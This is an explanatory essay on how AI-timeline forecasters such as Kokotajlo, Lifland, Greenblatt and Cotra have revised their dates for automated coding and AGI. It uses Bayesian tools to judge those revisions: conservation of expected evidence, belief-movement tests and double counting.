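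Ord and Greenblatt disagree partly about how much good different work would do. Suppose early work helps only if AI arrives within five years, and late work helps only if it arrives later. At Ord's one-in-five chance of early arrival, early work is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in its scenario as late work would in its own. At Greenblatt's 50%, which is for a somewhat different milestone, it only needs to do more good than late work. If early work also helps when AI arrives later, as Greenblatt expects, both thresholds are lower. So someone could accept all of Ord's argument about uncertainty and still spend all their time preparing for AI to arrive within five years.

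### Can unknown unknowns justify any number?

It's reasonable to allow for things nobody has thought of. The three forecasters in the August 2026 update used the same basic model but treated such unknowns in three different ways. Halstead became less confident, and Lifland moved the date later. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model. He became slightly more confident because three methods of predicting AC had given similar dates, and he moved AC one month earlier because events had closely followed AI 2027. He wrote that he wasn't aware of any other consideration strong enough to move him far. That is a fair summary of the known considerations, but it doesn't rule out unknown ones.

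The agreement among the three methods, which reassured Kokotajlo, also protects against fewer mistakes than it seems to. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument reduces the chance of error if it is independent of the first. The three methods used different evidence to set the level of capability required for AC, but they all used the same model and the same projections of computing power. A flaw in either would affect all three dates.

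The resulting forecasts for AC differ much more in their late dates than in their early ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the 10th percentiles all fall in the first half of 2027. The 90th percentile is April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Different parameters explain some of this gap, but a reader can't tell how much is due to the way each person allows for unknown unknowns.

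The formula does impose some discipline. To lower a model's probability from *m* to *t*, the chance of a flaw must be at least 1 − t/m. To raise it, the chance must be at least (t − m)/(1 − m). For a model that gives 70%:

| Published forecast | Smallest chance of a flaw that could justify it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 90% | 67% |

A forecaster who lowers 70% to 20% therefore has to say that the model is probably wrong, and readers may then question why its output was worth publishing. Lifland's increase from 43% to 60% for takeoffs under three years requires a weight of at least 30%. That would be a lot to attribute to unknown factors, but Lifland could name hardware automation as the main reason, and readers can argue about whether its effect would be that large.

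Halstead's reduction is smaller but harder to check. Halstead listed three specific concerns about the forecast for AC. AI's research judgment seemed to be improving faster than expected, which suggested an earlier date, as did newer information about training and investment. The third concern, that unreliable or misaligned AI might hold up coding, suggested a later one. Much of the case for a later AC must therefore rest on that third concern or on the unknown unknowns, but Halstead didn't say how much each contributed.

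Another reason Kokotajlo gave for his one-year delay in December 2025 was that he felt he should "err on the side of caution", which for him meant longer timelines. Caution should influence which precautions people take rather than the probabilities they forecast. A forecaster who fears looking foolish might consider a late date cautious, while a government that fears being unprepared would consider an early one cautious. If both adjust their forecasts to be cautious, they will report different probabilities on the same evidence.

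A forecaster can keep a preferred date from influencing the allowance for unknown unknowns by choosing the weight and the fallback before running the model. They can also ask what allowance they would have made if the output had fallen on the other side of the fallback. If the fallback is 2031, a forecaster who would move a model output of 2028 to 2030 because the model might be wrong, but would leave an output of 2035 unchanged, is using unknown unknowns to defend a preference for late dates.

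Forecasters should also keep the allowance visible beside the model's output after publication. Lifland recorded both December 2028 and 2030, so readers could see that the allowance looked too small in December 2025 and looked like a move in the wrong direction eleven months later.

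## What does Bayes' rule demand of a revision?

If a piece of news would raise a forecaster's credence, its failure to appear has to lower it. In an earlier example, a forecaster gave a 20% chance to a takeoff of under a year, and rose to 43% on learning that AI's speed-up of coding had doubled in six months. The speed-up doesn't double in 72 of the example's 100 imaginary worlds, and 8 of those 72 have a short takeoff, so without the doubling the credence falls to 11%. Beforehand, the forecaster has a 28% chance of ending up at 43% and a 72% chance of ending up at 11%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is the original 20%.

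This holds for any numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule its name: today's credence must equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later. If H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence, the proof takes two lines:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first line divides the worlds where H is true into those with the evidence and those without. The second rewrites each part using the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) and P(H | not E) are the two credences the forecaster might hold later, and P(E) and P(not E) are the chances of ending up with each.

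Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote about witch trials in 1631. The court took an accused woman's fear as proof of guilt, but it also took her calm as proof. A takeoff forecaster makes the same mistake by treating a jump in AI's abilities as a sign of a fast takeoff and a plateau as a sign that unused potential is building up for one. Either could be evidence for a fast takeoff, but not both. The mistake is hard to notice because only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so it helps to write down in advance what each would mean.

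The rule also limits how far a credence is likely to rise. If someone with credence *p* thinks there is a chance *c* that it will later reach *x* times *p*, those cases alone contribute *c* × *x* × *p* to the average of their possible later credences, which can't exceed *p*. So *c* is at most 1/*x*. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will go up tenfold.

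### Worry you can see coming

In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern that seems to break Bayes' rule. When a better AI model comes out, many people who try it become much more worried about AI, including some who had fully expected a better model.

Carlsmith was writing when GPT-4 was new, and used GPT-6 as the example. Suppose you give an 80% chance to GPT-6 being "scary smart". If it is, you'll put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your credence in catastrophe today should then be

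0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Somebody who expects all this but says 10% today, because the danger doesn't feel real yet, is being inconsistent.

Splitting the forecast into cases doesn't always help. You might imagine a scary GPT-6 from a safe distance and write down 20% for that case and 10% for the other, which gives 18%. The sum is correct, but the 20% isn't what you'd actually think with the model in front of you. Carlsmith shows how this could cost money. You agree now that if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, you'll sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. By your present numbers the ticket would be worth $20, so this looks like a good deal. Then the model comes out, your credence jumps to 50%, and you have to hand over a ticket you value at $50 for $30. (Collecting on such a ticket would be another problem.)

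Carlsmith had made this kind of mistake himself. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe given that such AI exists. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than 8% would warrant if he were facing machines that were better than humans at science and strategy, and he soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

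The argument depends on trusting your later self. A person with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they're on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate now. On AI, Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen much more of it. He adds that if people turn out less scared than they expected, they should count that as information too.

The same check works for takeoff speed. Someone who gives 15% to ASI arriving within a year of AC can imagine that a company announced AC this morning and ask what probability they would then give. If they would say 40%, averaged over the ways AC might plausibly arrive, and would stand by that number, their forecast should already be 40%. The forecast assumes that AC has arrived, so AC's arrival alone is not evidence about how long takeoff will last.

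### A sound forecaster can drift the wrong way

Carlsmith explains that Bayes' rule allows you to predict which way your credence will move, though people sometimes take the rule to forbid this. If you're 99% sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper, you can be 99% sure that your credence will rise. It will probably rise by one percentage point, but there's a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

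Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave this example. You're in a boat, and you think there's an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There's an 80% chance that you'll see no sign and go up to 10%, and a 20% chance that you'll see it and go down to zero. You can therefore predict that you'll probably become more worried about dying, even though you don't expect to die, but you can't predict that you'll become much more worried. Someone who sees no sign after the first mile and jumps to 50% has either learned something else or didn't really believe the 8%.

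Carlsmith also suggested that people should generally expect evidence to move them toward the truth. A commenter replied that this is "not at all true". If a waterfall is at the end of a long stretch of river, a traveller watching for it will grow more confident with every mile that there isn't one. And if you're predicting where a random walk will finish, about half of its steps will mislead you.

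Both have a point, as the boat example shows. Before the first mile, your average credence in the true outcome is 0.08 × 8% + 0.92 × 92%, or 85.3%. After the first mile it is 85.6%, so on average you get slightly closer to the truth. But in 72% of cases you see no sign, become more worried, and then survive, so the first mile usually moves you away from the truth even if you update correctly.

A steady drift in a forecaster's dates, earlier or later, doesn't by itself show a violation of Bayes' rule. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a LessWrong post, objects to the advice that anyone whose credence has been rising gradually should jump straight to where it seems to be heading. If you think that either someone will find a way to make AI safe or there will be a catastrophe, each month without a solution should slightly raise your credence in catastrophe, while a convincing solution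 would lower it sharply. The likely small rises balance the unlikely large fall, so jumping ahead would be a mistake.

Bayes' rule forbids forecasters from keeping their current forecast if they expect their later forecast to be higher on average. It also makes repeated swings between two numbers very unlikely. One of Carlsmith's readers worked out the odds for a forecaster who goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has at most a 2/3 chance, since a higher chance would put the average later forecast above 20%. Each fall has at most a 7/8 chance, since a higher chance would put the average below 30%. Ten round trips therefore have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is less than half a percent.

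All this assumes that the forecaster began with coherent probabilities over everything they might learn, which no real forecaster has. When the AI Futures Project realised that its model had left out retraining time, it was correcting an oversight, not observing an outcome to which it had given some probability. In such cases, Carlsmith warns against lowering a new estimate towards the old one just to look consistent. If the old estimate was too low, he thinks it's better to say "oops" and adopt the new one in full.

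### When nothing happens

A forecast can also change because time has passed. Take Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI, divided up by presidential term. If the present term ends without TED-AI, the other three periods have to add up to 100% instead of 72%, so he should divide each of them by 0.72:

| TED-AI arrives during | Early 2026 | January 2029, if it hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|
| the present presidential term | 28% | 0% |
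| the next term | 35% | 49% |
| the term after that | 13% | 18% |
| any later term | 24% | 33% |

If probability is spread evenly within each term, the median moves from mid-2031 to the spring of 2033. Kokotajlo's original median was slightly earlier, in December 2030, because he didn't spread his probability evenly. A newspaper could report in 2029 that he had delayed his forecast by almost two years, when he had only removed the part that hadn't come true.

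The new column is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. As of early 2026, there is a 28% chance that TED-AI arrives first and the credence in the second period falls to zero, and a 72% chance that it doesn't and the credence rises to 49%, so the average is still 35%.

There's a simple formula for how fast the median should move while nothing happens:

months later per month of waiting = density now / (2 × density at the median)

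Kokotajlo's forecast assigns a probability of about 9% per year both at the start and around the median, so each year that passes without the predicted event should at first move his median about half a year later. If a forecaster with a similar distribution moves the median back by two years in a single year, most of that shift must come from something other than the event not having happened yet.

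The 49%, 18% and 33% are what Kokotajlo should believe if he learns *only* that the first period has passed without TED-AI. In practice, forecasters usually have other evidence too. Kokotajlo expects AC before TED-AI, so if AC still hasn't arrived by the middle of 2028, he'll presumably have already moved most of the original 28% to later dates, leaving little to move in January 2029. If AC does arrive in 2028, reaching January without TED-AI needn't push his median into the 2030s.

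Waiting can have a stranger effect on forecasts of takeoff length. Take the forecaster in the earlier table of takeoff lengths, whose median was three years. Once AC has arrived, that forecaster's expectations should change like this for as long as ASI doesn't:

| Years since AC | Median length of the whole takeoff | Median time still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 1 | 3¾ years | 2¾ years |
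| 2 | 6 years | 4 years |
| 4 | 8 years | 4 years |

After two years of waiting, the forecaster should expect a longer wait than at the start, because the short takeoffs have been ruled out and those that remain are mostly slow.

If a predicted event hasn't happened yet, you should also change how much you trust the forecaster, but usually not by much. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares warnings about AI to a doctor who says that 100 mg of a new drug might not be safe, then says the same of 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, decides the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000 mg. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step, another gives no chance, and you start with a 50% probability that each is right. After three steps without a disaster, you should still give the first theory a 48.5%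 probability.

The stated probability matters, because if the doctor had said 90% each time, three failures would almost rule out the theory. A reader might give equal weight to Kokotajlo, who puts 28% on TED-AI by January 2029, and a sceptic who puts 5% on it. If TED-AI hasn't arrived by then, the reader should lower the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast from 50% to 43%. A reader who remembers only that he "predicted AI by 2029" can't make this calculation and will probably overreact.

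### Sixty-five years without AGI

The same reasoning can produce a forecast from almost no information. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and was told each year only what resources were going into it and that AGI hadn't arrived. Davidson asks what this person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human.

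Davidson's basic version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Laplace used a rule like this to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but Laplace's rule starts from 50%. Applied to AGI, it would have given researchers in 1956 an even chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson lets the starting point vary. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

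1 / (N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance one would have given to the very first year, and *v*, the number of "virtual successes", says how firmly one held that opinion. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates *v* with a starting chance of 1/100 and a hundred failures. With one virtual success the chance falls to 1/200, and with ten it falls only to 1/110.

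Davidson's central choice for the first year was 1/300, with *v* = 1. He based this loosely on how long other ambitious technologies had taken and how often something transforms the world of work. Counting 65 failures by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1/365. When *v* is 1, the chance of success within the next *k* years simplifies to k / (N + n + k − 1), so for the 16 years to the end of 2036 it is

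16 / (300 + 65 + 15) = 4.2%.

Laplace's rule, which amounts to N = 2, gives 16/82, or about 20%. Davidson also tried defining trials by growth in the number of researchers or in computing power instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so this put more trials in the period before 2036. His weighted estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Sixty-five years of failure only reduce the yearly chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/365. Davidson concluded that anyone who put AGI by 2036 below about 5% must mainly be relying on a belief that AGI would have looked centuries or millennia away in 1956. Failure lowers optimistic starting estimates much more. In a discussion under Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson considered someone who starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule makes early success so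 likely that, after failure through 2020, "impossible" has more than 90% of the weight and AGI by 2036 gets less than 2%. If the same person starts more pessimistically, replacing Laplace's 50% for the first year with 1/100, "impossible" ends up with only 29% and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 6.3%.

The main limitation of this 2021 method is that it ignores what AI can now do. Running it again at the end of 2026 adds six failures, which reduces the yearly chance from 1/365 to 1/371. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 10/380, or 2.6%, mainly because fewer years are left. Davidson left out evidence about AI's abilities on purpose and said that other evidence should then update the result. In 2021 he thought the omission made the near-term figures too high, since AI was still so far from AGI. Kokotajlo did use such evidence, and in early 2026 he gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving by January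 2029, more than ten times the formula's 2.6% for AGI by 2036.

The method also can't estimate how long takeoff will last. It requires a run of failed attempts to count, and there are none until AI reaches the first milestone, when takeoff begins.

### How much movement is too much?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test of Bayesian updating that requires only a forecaster's credences, not the evidence behind them. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence. Uncertainty at a credence of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

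The proof takes a little algebra. If a credence goes from *p* to *q*, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. Conservation of expected evidence means that *q* equals *p* on average, so the right side is zero on average. If the question is eventually resolved, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

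For example, someone about to watch two coin tosses gives two heads a 25% chance, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to zero, which is a movement of 1/16. If it's heads, the credence goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 3/16.

Greenblatt has published three credences in the full automation of AI research before 2029. Greenblatt (2025) recalled a figure of about 25% at the start of that year and lowered it to about 15%. The reasons are in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) and have to do with slower progress than Greenblatt had thought possible. In early 2026, after stronger models came out, the figure rose to "perhaps 26%", according to Redwood Research. This gives

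movement: (0.15 − 0.25)² + (0.26 − 0.15)² = 0.022

reduction in uncertainty: 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.26 × 0.74 = −0.005

Greenblatt lowered the forecast, then raised it, and ended very slightly less certain than at the start. The passage of time doesn't explain these changes either. If automation had been equally likely in every month, eight months without it would have lowered the 25% to between 21% and 22%. Greenblatt probably thought it much less likely in 2025 than in 2028, in which case the passage of time explains even less of the fall. It can't explain the rise at all, because the chance of something happening before a fixed deadline should shrink as time passes without it happening.

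Movement and reduction in uncertainty only have to match on average, over all the ways things could have gone, so the mismatch doesn't show that Greenblatt overreacted twice. In the coin example, after a first toss of heads, someone who reasons perfectly goes from 25% to 50%. The movement is 0.0625, but uncertainty has risen, so its reduction is −0.0625. The mismatch is more than four times Greenblatt's.

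A single path could in principle contain enough movement to count against a forecaster. For a Bayesian who starts at 25%, movement can average at most 0.1875. Because movement is never negative, it can exceed 3.75 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin's sharper bound lowers this threshold to about 2.35. Greenblatt would have to change direction almost two hundred times before 2029 to reach that by swinging between 15% and 26%. Too little movement on one path is even weaker evidence. If a forecaster's credence in a fast takeoff slides gradually towards zero over years, the movement is tiny, but that may be the right response to an absence of news.

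The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than expected under Bayes' rule. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a stable habit. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend the main version of the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. The total movement in Greenblatt's three numbers is less than 0.03.

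Most published revisions about AI can't be used for the test because they're changes in a median date. A change in a probability can be judged large or small against a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but dates have no such scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be quite normal for a Bayesian if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A forecaster who wants others to be able to check for overreaction should therefore keep publishing probabilities for the same few events by the same fixed dates.

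*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Forecasters of takeoff speed see mostly weak evidence, since each new model reveals a little about AI's present abilities and very little about how fast AI would go from AC to ASI. If they're like other people, they probably revise their forecasts too much after ordinary releases and too little after the rare finding that is strong evidence.

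### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule allows a forecaster to multiply likelihood ratios, but the second ratio has to take the first piece of evidence into account:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for E₁ × ratio for E₂ given E₁

Once a forecaster has counted a piece of evidence, anything that was bound to follow from it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast further. Suppose a report about AI progress favours a short takeoff by 3 to 1, and two forecasters read it and each announce that they have updated accordingly. A third forecaster, who initially gives a short takeoff a 20% probability, reads the report and hears both announcements. The report should raise the third forecaster's probability to 43%, and if the first two knew nothing else, their announcements should leave it there. Counting the report and both announcements as separate evidence would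 multiply the odds by 27 and give 87%.

Takeoff forecasters listen to each other. A history published by the AI Futures Project shows Lifland's median for AGI moving from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, which Lifland attributes at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In August 2025, Kokotajlo reported a median of about the end of 2029 after what he called a good conversation with Greenblatt, whose view he said he "directionally" agreed with. There's nothing wrong with either change, since other people's opinions are evidence. But an outsider who saw Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both become less bullish that month shouldn't treat their revisions as independent evidence.

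A credence can also keep creeping in one direction because the same evidence is being counted repeatedly. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* imagined hearing one person after another announce that they now believe something, on technical grounds you can't assess. Each announcement should move you a little, but if they all rest on the same few facts, you can easily end up more convinced than you would be if you knew the facts themselves. The right correction is then to move partway back, and jumping to where the trend seems to lead would make the error worse.

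One forecaster working alone can also double count. A possible case is Kokotajlo's slightly greater confidence in August 2026, after coding uplift, revenue and time horizons had all pointed to almost the same date for AC. The evidence is the agreement among the methods, and its strength depends on how likely they were to agree if the date is wrong. Suppose they had an 80% chance of agreeing if the date is about right. If their errors were unrelated, they might have had only a 20% chance of agreeing on a wrong date. The likelihood ratio would then be 4, which would raise a forecaster's probability that the date is about right from 60% to 86%.

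But Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three. Even without calculating the results, he could have had a sense that AC was about two years off, and this could have influenced his guesses at both the revenue needed for AC and the uplift. If so, the methods might have had a 70% chance of agreeing on a wrong date. The ratio is then only 8/7, and 60% becomes 63%. His modest increase in confidence is about what the second calculation would support. The test would have been better if three people had each chosen the parameters for one method without talking to each other.

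Greenblatt warns about a subtler case in a footnote to the early 2026 forecast. When AI turns out to be more useful for research than expected, that suggests full automation is closer and means progress will be faster from now on. Shortening the timeline separately for each reason would count the speedup twice, because Greenblatt already expected progress to speed up as automation approached and had included this in the timeline. Learning that the world is further along that path is a single update, which already accounts for the faster progress.

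One reader raised a similar objection to Davidson's prior. Davidson had lowered the starting chance because AGI is "highly ambitious", then lowered it again for 65 years of failure, but the reader suggested that perhaps we only know AGI is highly ambitious because of those 65 years. Davidson replied that people could have called it that in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour, and that other technologies on that scale had taken decades. But he accepted that knowing about the failure might have influenced his choice of range for the starting chance. If it did, he had counted the failure twice, and his estimates of the chance of AGI were too low.

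## How have forecasters revised their numbers, and on what evidence?

In January 2026, after several newspapers had misreported Kokotajlo's dates, Lifland compiled a history of both their medians from old posts, survey answers and forecasting sites. The AI Futures Project published it. These are the medians for AGI, by which the two now mean TED-AI:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
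| 2018 | about 2070 (reconstructed) | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 (reconstructed) | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
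| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

According to the AI Futures Project, both medians moved a year and a half earlier in April, and the last row subtracts that amount. In August the group said its timelines had become slightly shorter again. Between January and August, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and then to November 2027, while Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

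Kokotajlo never stated the first two medians. Lifland guessed them from Kokotajlo's forecasts on the site Metaculus, which gave AI a 30% chance in 2018, and a 40% chance in early 2020, of matching humans by 2040. The medians depend on what Kokotajlo expected after 2040. If he thought every year equally likely, his 2018 median was 2055. If he thought each year had the same chance given that AI hadn't matched humans yet, it was 2061. It was 2070 only if the probability per year dropped by about half after 2040. For early 2020, the first two assumptions give 2045 and 2047. We know for certain only that his probability for 2040 rose by ten percentage points, and the twenty-year fall between those rows may have been closer to ten years.

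The event being forecast also changed from row to row. Kokotajlo's November 2020 median of 2030 was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. In late 2023 he was forecasting when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The steepest drop in his record, from 2050 to 2030 within a year, is therefore partly due to a change in the event he was forecasting, and Lifland's history includes no reason for the rest.

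### What moved the dates

Some revisions followed new measurements. In July 2022, Lifland moved the forecast from 2060 to 2050 because AI had done far better than forecasters expected on MATH and MMLU, which test competition mathematics and general knowledge. The earlier date was close to one published by someone else. At the time, Lifland was discounting short timelines, reasoning that people who already believe in them are more likely to choose to work on AI safety.

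Other revisions followed changes to a model. Between April and November 2025, Lifland moved his median to a date four years later. Two of those years came from the combination of corrections to the AI 2027 model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down ("downlift"). The other two came from intermediate results of the model that replaced it.

An earlier version of the group's modelling had moved the two forecasters' dates in opposite directions. In December 2024 it gave shorter timelines than Lifland expected, and Lifland moved from 2035 to 2032. Two months later Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because Lifland and a colleague had convinced him that AI would still have many gaps to close after it mastered the benchmarks. A result that lies between two forecasts should pull them together, but the model's inputs were largely its builders' own judgments, so some of the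 convergence was just the two forecasters listening to each other.

Kokotajlo wrote that the argument probably convinced him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) had already shaped his intuitions. If so, the argument mostly helped him revise his forecast using evidence he already had.

The largest revisions are the least explained. Lifland's median fell by twelve years between July 2022 and January 2024, but he wrote, "I forget exactly why". The reason was probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI, but it is unclear from the history whether he was responding to something he saw there, his new colleagues' views, or public news. The revisions of 2025 and 2026 were mostly of one or two years and have pages of explanation. A forecaster who records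 only dates can't later tell whether the evidence behind them still holds.

### April 2026: two parameters

The April revision followed a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend than the old one. Newly tested models had also kept up the fast pace that began in 2024. After looking further at the older data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought AC would require from three years of human work to one.

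A simplified calculation gives a sense of what each change does. Suppose that AI can now do one-hour tasks, that growth is exponential, and that a year of work is 2,000 hours. The wait for AC is then:

| Doubling time | AC requires 3 years of work | AC requires 1 year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

Together, the two changes shorten the wait by 25 months. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 19 of those months, depending on which change you make first. The group's full model has shorter waits because growth speeds up and AI helps with the research. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half.

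Lifland's forecast moved about as far, even though Lifland cut the doubling time by less and the group listed no change in Lifland's requirement. This is because a given percentage cut takes more months off a longer wait. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5 shortens a six-year wait by 18%, or about 13 months, and the new data presumably account for the rest of the change.

The evidence for the two parameters differs a lot in quality. The doubling time comes from measurements, but no data exist on the time horizon an AC needs, because nobody has observed an AC. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of that horizon because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model released in February. The same model was one of the new points on the trend. Kokotajlo counted the same fact twice if the model was impressive only because it could do longer tasks, but using it for both purposes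 is fine if it was more useful than its time horizon suggested.

### Greenblatt changes direction twice

Greenblatt's credence in the full automation of AI research before 2029 fell from 25% to 15% in 2025, then rose to about 26% in early 2026. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and successful attempts are reinforced), which might have led to eight-hour time horizons by August. According to Redwood Research, time horizons did grow faster in 2025, doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024. But the data fitted a one-time jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, and several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced a large improvement.

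Greenblatt then estimated that for automation to happen before 2029, AI would probably need to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. This would require the length of tasks AI can do to double every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave it a 25% chance. From there, automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps three to eighteen months after that.

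Greenblatt lowered the chance of automation by the start of 2033 much less, from 50% to 45%. Half of the ten points taken from the years before 2029 moved to the next four years, raising their share from 25% to 30%. The same observations showed that progress was too slow for the earliest dates but at or above the long-run trend, which made it less likely that AI would stall soon after GPT-4.

Greenblatt's post had GPT-5 in its title, and a reader asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to one model that OpenAI might have designed to be cheap. Greenblatt replied that most of the update came from the rest of the year, and that the release was only a prompt to write it up (Redwood Research, 2025).

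The reversal in 2026 began with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2. Both were well above Greenblatt's expectations, but this alone changed little, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat expectations again. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Greenblatt had a 20% credence that progress had sped up for good, and that a model as strong as the first had a 60% chance of appearing if it had and a 30% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio of 2 raises the credence to 33%. Without a lasting speed-up, the next model should have fallen back towards the trend, so a second surprise might have only a 15% chance, compared with 60% if the speed-up was lasting. That likelihood ratio of 4 raises the credence to 67%.

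Redwood Research lists other reasons for the change besides Opus 4.6, including demonstrations in which AI completed software projects that would take people months or years, and an expected increase in the computing power used for training. Greenblatt didn't say how much each contributed.

Greenblatt marks one prediction as wrong, which underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Greenblatt had missed that easy checking both lets companies train AI on such tasks and lets the AI keep testing and repairing its own work while it does them. As evidence against shorter timelines, Greenblatt noted that AI still had poor judgment in many areas and that this was improving much more slowly.

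A few months before this reversal, Greenblatt had written down how the events of 2026 would change the forecast, which forecasters rarely do in advance. Anthropic was predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Greenblatt gave that a 6% chance. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt would raise this to about 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers inside AI companies three times as fast and usually finishing multi-week tasks there. If 2026 went as expected, Greenblatt's timelines would get slightly longer. This pattern is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. But the outcomes Greenblatt considered differed only in how fast AI progressed overall, and none included AI improving quickly at easily checked software tasks while its judgment lagged behind.

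### Cotra, from 2050 to the early 2030s

Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and its median date for transformative AI (TAI) was 2050. Two years later her median was 2040, a change Stein-Perlman (2022) announced in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

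Most of her revision seems to have come from rethinking what AI must be able to do to be transformative, which was the reason she listed first. In 2020 she had assumed it must do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting AI would soon manage the rest. She also corrected her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by nearly a factor of ten. She ranked surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks low among her reasons, partly because she hadn't been following it closely.

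The revision didn't fix the report's worst error, its low estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the stranger parts of the report held up well, including measuring all progress as if it were extra computing power. The worst error was in an ordinary growth rate, which critics will naturally examine less closely than the strange parts of a forecast.

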